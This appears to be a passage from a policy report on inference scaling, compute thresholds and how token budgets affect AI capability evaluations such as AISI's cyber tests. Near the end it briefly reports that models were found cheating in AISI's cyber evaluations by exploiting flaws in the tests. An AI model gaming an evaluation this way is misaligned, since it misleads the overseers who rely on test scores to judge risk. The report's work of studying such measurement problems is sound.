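Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula its training took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If an H200 handles 50 requests at a time at the limits calculated earlier, and costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about 31 cents. Ord's rule then gives:

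| Attempts per question | FLOP per question | Cost per question | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 0.03 cents | 10^24 |
| 27 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 0.8 cents | 10^25 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 3 cents | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 31 cents | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The model would match one at the EU threshold for less than a cent per question, but its legal status is the same in every row of the table. Pistillo and Villalobos's rate is slightly more generous, since it implies that between 100 and 1,000 attempts would match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

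Whether repeated attempts are cheap depends on the number of questions. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier. Someone with 10,000 difficult questions could make 1,000 attempts at each for about $3,100. A service that did the same for ten million questions a day would spend $140 million in about six weeks.

Response time matters here, though not for a training total. Twenty H200s could run all 1,000 attempts at once and finish in about half a minute. If the model used the same million tokens on one long chain of reasoning, at 35 tokens per second, the user would wait eight hours.

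The table is only a rough guide. The exchange rate varies by task, and the last two rows are probably too optimistic for tasks without a good way to check answers. The starting point is also uncertain, because many current models already reason at length by default, so their baseline performance includes some of the gain before anyone adds more attempts. Direct tests at several token budgets, like those of the UK AI Security Institute, are more reliable than any general rate.

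### Inference inside training

All of this concerns inference at deployment, when somebody uses the finished model. Ord's essay distinguishes deployment inference from inference that a developer uses to train the next model.

The second use can work like AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Its neural network could suggest a move instantly, but it played much better when it also searched through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of that search, which improved its instant suggestions. DeepMind then ran the search with the improved network and repeated the cycle. The final network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. A language-model developer could similarly have a model reason at length, then train a new one to reach the same answers directly, without the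 extra computation when people use it.

The two uses create different problems for thresholds. Extra inference at deployment never enters the training total, so a small model can perform like a large one without any change in its legal status. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. (By the rule of thumb it would be closer to 6 × 10^26.)

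Inference run as part of training counts towards the total under the EU rules. In a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ord (2025) writes that the EU threshold requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could build and use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. This may overstate the gap. The developer has to notify the Commission soon after learning that a model will pass the threshold, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference.

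Counting this inference may not be enough to bring a smaller developer over the threshold either. Suppose the company with the 70-billion-parameter model uses it to make 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems, keeps the best answer to each, and trains on those. Generating the trillion tokens in those attempts takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and costs about $310,000. The training total rises by 14%, to 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below 10^25. How much the model would improve is uncertain. Ord notes that the cycle could stall quickly with language models, and by late 2025 he had not seen a laboratory make it work.

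The GovAI report is also more favourable to thresholds than the essay. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference at deployment "threatens to break this entire approach". The report, from October, argues that inference complicates thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them, mainly because large models benefit from extra inference too. The most capable systems will therefore probably still use a lot of training compute. This supports using thresholds to find those systems, but a smaller model with enough inference could still reach a fixed level of danger.

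### No duty attaches to inference

Ansari surveyed compute-threshold regimes in September 2026 and found that none bases an obligation on inference compute. The survey covers the EU AI Act, the revoked US order of 2023 and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code. It leaves out the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but their thresholds also count only training compute.

According to Ord's GovAI report, the code of practice that accompanies the EU Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. Inference compute can therefore affect how a developer has to assess a model that the Act already covers. It doesn't help bring a model under the Act unless the Commission designates the model individually because of the model's capabilities.

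### Combined scores

The most direct remedy is to put both kinds of compute into one number. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call this measure imperfect and don't give values for a and b. Ord's rule would make b about 0.7 times a, but a law using that ratio would set a fixed value for a rate that varies by task and changes as methods improve.

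A threshold that counted inference compute would also have to define it. The total over a model's lifetime would mostly measure how much the model is used. Compute per question is a better indicator of ability, but the user often chooses it, and it can vary a thousandfold from one question to the next. Pistillo and Villalobos run into this problem when they propose converting unusually high inference compute into extra training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of 10^11, so they count it as a 10^26 model. But 10^11 FLOP is roughly the compute needed for a single token, not a whole answer. Also, 10^15 is four orders of magnitude more than 10^11, not three as they state.

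A developer knows the training part of the score before release, but could know the inference part only by enforcing a maximum. It can't do that if it publishes the model's parameters. Ord's essay raises the more basic objection that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a combined threshold would regulate how people use them.

Ord suggests a simpler version that keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of compute at inference. Before release, a developer can determine both how much compute went into training and whether the model had this kind of later training. However, training models to reason is now so common that this would come close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 for everyone.

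### Duties on systems, companies and cloud providers

Regulators could instead put duties on the deployed system. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can declare the budget and run the tests before release, and auditors can check the declaration against the logs later. For downloadable models, the declaration would be only a statement in the documentation.

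A limit per call also doesn't limit the total. In the example above, each of the 1,000 attempts is a separate call of 1,000 tokens, so a user could make all of them under a very strict per-call limit. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, which is a good reason to also test with a budget for the whole task.

Goemans and colleagues look beyond the model and its developer. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility, but they are open about the obstacles to each option:

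- **Companies that build products on a model** could test their own systems. They know which tools they have added, but there are a great many of them, and most do nothing dangerous.
- **Developers as organizations** could have duties that apply whatever the size of a particular model. A regulator can identify a large company before it releases anything, but this approach doesn't work well for downloadable models or loosely organized projects.
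- **Cloud providers** could verify customers' identities and look for unusual patterns of computation. They could do this only while a model is in use, and would face serious privacy problems. Dangerous work might also not use enough compute to stand out.

The critics mainly object that the base model still determines what tools and extra inference can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models should stay. But they reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

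The remedies differ most in when anyone could measure the relevant quantity:

| Remedy | Who could measure it | When | Known before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Developer for training, operator for inference | Partly during use | Only with an enforced maximum |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Developer | During training | Yes |
| Declared budget, with tests at the maximum | Developer, checked by auditors | Before release, then from logs | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
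| Duties on large developers | Regulator, from company records | At any time | Yes |
| Monitoring by cloud providers | Cloud provider | During use | No |

Testing at a declared maximum seems the most useful addition for hosted models, because it measures ability directly. Regulators would still need the training threshold as a first filter.

### Thresholds in MIRI's proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has proposed much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The prohibition would cover new models at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), but people could keep using existing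 models. Governments would track AI chips, and inspectors would check whether each site was using them for training or inference. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

This lets someone other than the developer measure the training total before release. But the limit on chips restricts training much more than inference. Sixteen H100s at an MFU of 40% would take five years to do 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate, could run the 70-billion-parameter model above and answer about 2,400 questions a day, with 1,000 attempts at each.

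Ruiloba Portilla examined whether inference would defeat these thresholds. The analysis came from a MIRI fellowship but is not an official MIRI position. In the benchmark data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The gain from extra tokens depended on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more.

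Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference. By Ord's rule, if 1,000 times more inference is possible, keeping every system below the ability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would mean prohibiting training above about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly below the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring. The plateaus in the data suggest that such a limit would be stricter than necessary for many tasks. But the data cover only single runs of each benchmark, and the largest gains come from repeated attempts with a checker.

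Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about inference done during training, and reports that MIRI's proposal also has a limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training. The million-problem example above would exceed this limit if inspectors counted the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP needed to generate the answers, but not if they counted only the training on them.

### Large-scale inference is expensive too

The best defense of training thresholds is that a company needs a great deal of hardware to offer heavy inference to millions of people. If each question takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can answer only a hundredth as many questions. Inference capacity is also scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

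A company with that much hardware also has a reason to train large models. In an example from Epoch AI's article on allocating compute, a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times more training allows ten times less inference for the same quality, the developer can spend 10 on each and cut its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest plan gives training a share of

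α ÷ (α + β)

At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4 to 1, training uses 58% of the compute. A developer that expects to use 10^26 FLOP on inference would use about 1.4 × 10^26 on training, which is above every threshold now in law. The training total should therefore still identify most of the companies that serve advanced AI to the public, even though it excludes the compute they use to do so.

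The argument doesn't apply to someone who needs only a few answers. The buyer of 10,000 questions at 31 cents each has no reason to train a large model, and can use a downloadable one that somebody else trained below the threshold. This matters most for tasks such as finding security flaws, where the attacker can often check an answer by running it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one group of benchmarks drops about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Even at the slowest of these rates, the buyer's $3,100 bill would fall to about $115 after one year.

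## Capability scores: the UK AI Security Institute's tests at different budgets

If extra inference makes a model more capable, a test score depends on how much inference the tester allows. Governments and developers use such scores to judge whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. A score that is too low could lead to the model's release with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the inference budget affects scores.

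Testers usually stop a model after a certain number of tokens, steps or minutes, to limit costs and treat every model alike. This doesn't affect the score if the model has already finished or is hopelessly stuck. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with the security company Irregular, many models got stuck early until about November 2025, but newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

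### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and their AISI colleagues studied 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the first five benchmarks below under identical conditions. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results, which cover ten models on one and five on the other.

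| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model does | Cap per attempt (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Answers expert questions from many fields | 5 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | Completes jobs on a command line | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Changes the code of real software projects | 30 |
| HealthBench | 100 | Replies in difficult medical conversations | 10 |
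| Narrow cyber tasks | 71 | Finds weaknesses in isolated test systems | 50 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Works through a simulated attack on a company network | 100 |

The caps cover everything the model reads and writes. An agent typically rereads its earlier work at every step, so a run of 10 million tokens contains far less than 10 million tokens of new text. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary the model wrote.

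On the first five benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, with up to 999 submissions per attempt. In five attempts, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. An attempt also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The cyber results come from five attempts per task, all with feedback.

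### Building the curve

For each attempt, the researchers note how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The attempt counts as a failure at any budget below that number and as a success at any budget above it. The score at a budget of t tokens is therefore

score(t) = attempts solved within t tokens ÷ all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and fails twice. Its score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 10 million. Averaging the scores at each budget over all tasks in a benchmark gives the model's capability curve. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, an attempt's score at a given budget is that of the best answer the model has submitted by then.

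This method needs only one set of long runs to give a score at every smaller budget. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out in its review of ways to measure ability that an agent may plan differently when its budget is smaller, as a worker does with a day for a job instead of a week. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might therefore score higher than the curve from a 10-million-token run suggests. METR says it's unclear how large this effect is.

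The curve also can't fall, since a later mistake never cancels a correct answer. The score is therefore almost guaranteed to rise at least a little with budget, and the useful finding is how much it rises.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at their own cap. The last column below divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

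| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
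| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over six models, and the wide margins suggest that some models gained almost nothing on FrontierMath while others gained more than 20 points.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets would do little to raise scores on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget than Humanity's Last Exam scores did, and all six models were still improving at the budget cap. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference.

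AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summer 2026 blog post about the same research, gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

The main reason is the starting budget. TerminalBench limits each task by time instead of tokens, with limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range, while the blog post starts near the bottom. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so the lower starting point is probably closer to what most tasks normally get, and the 1.3-point gain therefore understates the effect of the usual limits.

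The blog post's percentages also seem to be relative increases rather than percentage points. The post gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens, but the paper reports a gain of only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A rise from 36% to 44%, for example, is a gain of 8 points and a relative increase of about 22%.

The usual budgets are partly guesses, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for earlier results didn't state a token limit.

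### Time horizons

AISI also uses budgets to estimate how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. It isn't the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it. Researchers find out how long people take on many tasks, have the model attempt each one several times, and fit a curve of the form

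success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is eight hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks when β is 1, but only on 30-minute tasks when β is 0.5.

The curve averages over quite different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

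AISI estimates 80% time horizons for its narrow cyber tasks, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. To estimate the horizon at a smaller token budget, it counts any success that came after the budget ran out as a failure and refits the curve. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

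### Why caps cut off long tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The number of tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task 60 times as long therefore needed about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. (The same post says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task millions. Those round figures imply a steeper rise than the fitted powers do, so the powers are probably the better guide.)

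Under a fixed token cap, a model can therefore make a full attempt at short tasks but may run out of tokens on long ones. The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, is an extreme case. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

A cap 20 times higher raised the estimated horizon only about sevenfold, though, so the cap isn't the only obstacle. If it were, models would have finished tasks at least 20 times as long. Either the models can't do many of the longer tasks, or AISI has too few long tasks to detect the full gain.

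Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects to attributing all of this to compute increasing a model's ability. People also need more hours for bigger jobs, and nobody says the extra hours made them more skilled. As long as a model's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost, the extra tokens are just the work the task requires. Extra compute counts as a boost in ability only when returns diminish and that fraction grows.

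This is a good reason to interpret a longer horizon carefully, but it makes low caps look worse. A 2.5-million-token cap on a task that needs 10 million is like stopping an employee two hours into an eight-hour job and recording a failure. The models also seem to cost far less than people. AISI's average run with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10, while an expert paid an illustrative $100 an hour would cost $1,400 for a 14-hour task.

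### The effect on trends

A low cap also makes progress look slower if newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 30 minutes at 50 million, while a newer one has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours at the same budgets. Between the two models, the horizon grows eightfold (three doublings) at the lower budget and 28-fold (4.8 doublings) at the higher one.

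AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 160-fold. A government planning its cyber defences would want to know which rate is closer to the truth.

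Both rates are faster than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which was also at 2.5 million tokens and covered models from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded the trend. The choice of models therefore matters at least as much as the choice of budget.

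Whether newer models gain more also depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each curve rises once a model starts to succeed. Newer models had clearly steeper curves on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no pattern on the other three benchmarks with enough tasks to compare. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend over time in the gain per token. AISI's statement that newer models benefit disproportionately is well supported for cyber tasks but may not hold in general.

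Most of the improvement between generations came from solving more kinds of tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less regular, appearing on four of the six benchmarks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, and average scores don't show these declines.

### How much to trust a 14-hour horizon

According to AISI's May post, the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. An estimate of 14 hours is therefore an extrapolation. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable for the same reason.

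With the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. These results also fit poorly with the idea that caps cut off long tasks first. The hours a task takes a human are only a rough guide to how many tokens a particular model will need.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates in its own task suite were within a factor of four of the true time. METR's published error ranges often extend a factor of two in each direction.

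The formula can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its results improve. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve dropped more steeply, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon. METR also found that other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100%. AISI also uses the 80% horizon, so its estimates may have a similar problem.

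These errors affect a comparison between budgets less than they affect either estimate alone, because the tasks and human times are the same at both budgets. A sevenfold difference is also larger than most of the errors METR describes. It seems safe to say that the larger budget raises the horizon several times over, but the number 14 is mostly a result of the suite having too few long tasks.

### Budgets and queue depth

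A token budget resembles the queue depth in a storage test, because the tester chooses it and a larger value usually raises the headline number. Feedback is more like a cache, because it can greatly improve the result and the real user may or may not have it. Choosing a scoring rule is like choosing whether to report the average or the 90th percentile of response times. An engineer would need to know all three to reproduce a capability score.

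The analogy between load on a drive and a model's token budget fails when the tester raises them. More load lengthens the drive's response times, but a larger token budget usually raises the model's score. It also makes the test slower and more expensive. The score has no sudden drop comparable to the sharp rise in a drive's response times near full load.

An advertised IOPS figure is usually an upper limit on a drive's performance, whereas a capability score from a run that ended too early is a lower limit on what the model can do. A storage vendor therefore has a reason to test under heavy load, while a developer that wants to show its model is harmless has a reason to test with a small budget.

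### Who gets feedback, and which answer counts

A larger budget helps more when the model can find out whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit again raised its score by 25.2 points with feedback but only 9.3 without. Somebody who asks a difficult factual question normally has no answer key, so the lower figure is more relevant to that person. Programmers and attackers can often check their own results, so AISI's cyber tests, which always gave feedback, are fairly realistic in this respect. (Their targets were undefended, which is less realistic.)

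Counting any correct answer is generous, because a model that submits five different answers without feedback gets full credit if one is right, but a user would still have to work out which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer instead, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest fall was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. That can only be true when the last answer is counted, because resubmitting added 12.7 points on that benchmark even without feedback.

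On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models submit again raised scores by about 14 points on average, while almost doubling the token budget raised them by 0.3. For anyone comparing two published scores on this benchmark, the number of answers each model could submit is therefore a bigger concern than its token budget.

The way testers divide a budget matters as well. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded:

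| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

With the same models and the same number of tokens, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam is 42% or 61%, depending on how the tokens are divided into attempts. Short attempts work well there because each question needs little work. On the software benchmarks, short attempts help only near the top of the budget range, since an agent needs enough tokens in each attempt to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that at the largest budgets, agents no longer improved faster than repeated independent attempts would.

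The HealthBench figure may be too high. A language model grades the answers, and its errors are large. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the model scores answers too high about as often as too low. But each attempt gets the score of its best answer, and taking the highest of several noisy scores favours those that are too high. In their check, the model scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would be scored that much too high 84% of the time. The errors tend to occur on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but more attempts would still raise the score somewhat even if the answers got no better.

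Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR reviews suspicious runs by hand before it publishes a time horizon. Without such a check, some late successes in a long run could come from exploiting a flaw in the test.

### Small samples and the cost of larger ones

FrontierMath has the largest gain per tenfold increase in budget, but the study used only 12 of its problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to solving 1.4 more problems. The 12 problems are also public, and newer models' training data may include them. The Last Ones is a single task, so it can show that long attacks need large budgets but not how often they do.

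Any developer of a leading model can afford larger samples at large token budgets. With a 50-million-token cap, AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60 and the average run cost $10. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to a model's success rate, so each successive gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. The first such gain requires 2 million more tokens per attempt, going from 2 million to 4 million, while the same gain at the top of the range requires 25 million more.

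An attacker also may not choose the budget with the highest score. Irregular suggests comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $0.40 at 2 million tokens and $10 at 50 million, a success in AISI's example costs $8 at the small budget and $33 at the large one. Many short attempts are therefore the better choice for an attacker who will accept any of many targets, but one who needs a particular target may have to pay for long attempts, because some tasks can't be solved in 2 million tokens. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

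Evaluators may be able to get some of this information with less compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, fits a statistical model to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. With this method, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, whereas the full evaluation needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may be enough to rank two models, but they can't yet replace long ones for finding out what a model can do at its best.

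### When one score is enough

METR thinks a single score is fine if the curve of score against token budget is flat. The clearest case is HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. A hospital comparing them on it would learn almost nothing from results at other budgets. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely change beyond 16 million tokens, so one score at that budget is nearly as informative as the curve.

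A curve can flatten for opposite reasons, though. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early because it wasn't capable enough to continue, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the 32 steps. Readers can tell the two cases apart by the height of the curve, but not from a statement that extra budget "made no difference".

A fixed, low budget can also be useful for tracking progress. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because recent models solve nearly everything in the suite without the cap. Like testing every drive at the same queue depth, this gives a fair ranking at that budget. The 60% difference in trend shows that the measured rate of progress is also specific to that budget.

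For a safety decision, a high score on a small budget is stronger evidence than a low one. If a model completes a dangerous task with 2.5 million tokens, the tester knows it can do so, and a test with a larger budget would add little. A failure at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence that the model is safe, unless its score has already levelled off as the budget increased. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

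## What should accompany a capability score

A low score is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to do well, so a developer that publishes one also has to explain how it ran the test. Apart from the token budget, the score can depend on the software that reads the answers, the number format, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

### Conditions that change a score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) varied the test conditions and kept the model fixed, except in the last row, where it compressed the model. All results below are for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

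| What changed | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on answer length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Rule for finding the final answer in the text | GSM8K | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Prompt format and scoring method | MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 21.1% | 77.2% |
| Order of five worked examples in the prompt | MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |
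| Quantization from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | HumanEval (programming) | 84.76% | 87.80% |

Some of the lowest scores come from mistakes, such as allowing only eight tokens for a mathematics problem. The 21.1% came from software that looked for the answer letter in the wrong place. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that the model was weak. In the second row, even the model's answers are identical, and the lowest score comes from a rule that sometimes picked up an intermediate result.

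Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, made much less difference. The HumanEval score dropped by five problems out of 164, which could be chance. A 4-bit version of another model, Mistral-7B, scored slightly higher than the original.

Verma also recommends reporting the share of answers that hit the length limit. At 256 tokens, 59% of answers hit it and the score was 52%. At 512 tokens, only 3% did and the score was 92%. A higher limit could therefore add at most three points, and going to 1,024 tokens added about one. Raising the limit again to 4,096 tokens didn't turn a single wrong answer into a right one. This share is much cheaper to measure than a whole capability curve, and it shows whether the limit could be holding the score down. (The calculation is less exact for agents, which may plan around their budget.)

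The software that runs the model also affects its score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who found that changing only this software moved one model's GSM8K score by up to 16.6 points. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the software.

### Choosing among models and runs

A score for one model also leaves out what people can do with several. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question. It estimated that picking the best model for each question would cut errors by 54% on average, compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Picking a correct answer from several runs would cut errors by 82%.

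The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", overstates this. For a model that scores 80%, removing 82% of the errors would raise the score to 96.4%. The 54% figure also gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with few remaining errors. The average score rises from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is only about 36% fewer errors. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models.

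Both figures assume a perfect selector, which for the 82% figure is a judge that always recognizes a correct answer and needs no resources to do so. On a multiple-choice test, even random guesses would score well with such a judge. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). Attackers who can test an exploit by running it nearly have such a judge, but someone who asks a model how to grow a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether the answer was right.

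### What system cards disclose

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its executive summary gives Anthropic's main biological judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The summary doesn't give a token budget, number of attempts or margin of error for this judgement, and the evaluations behind it take up about 16 pages of the card.

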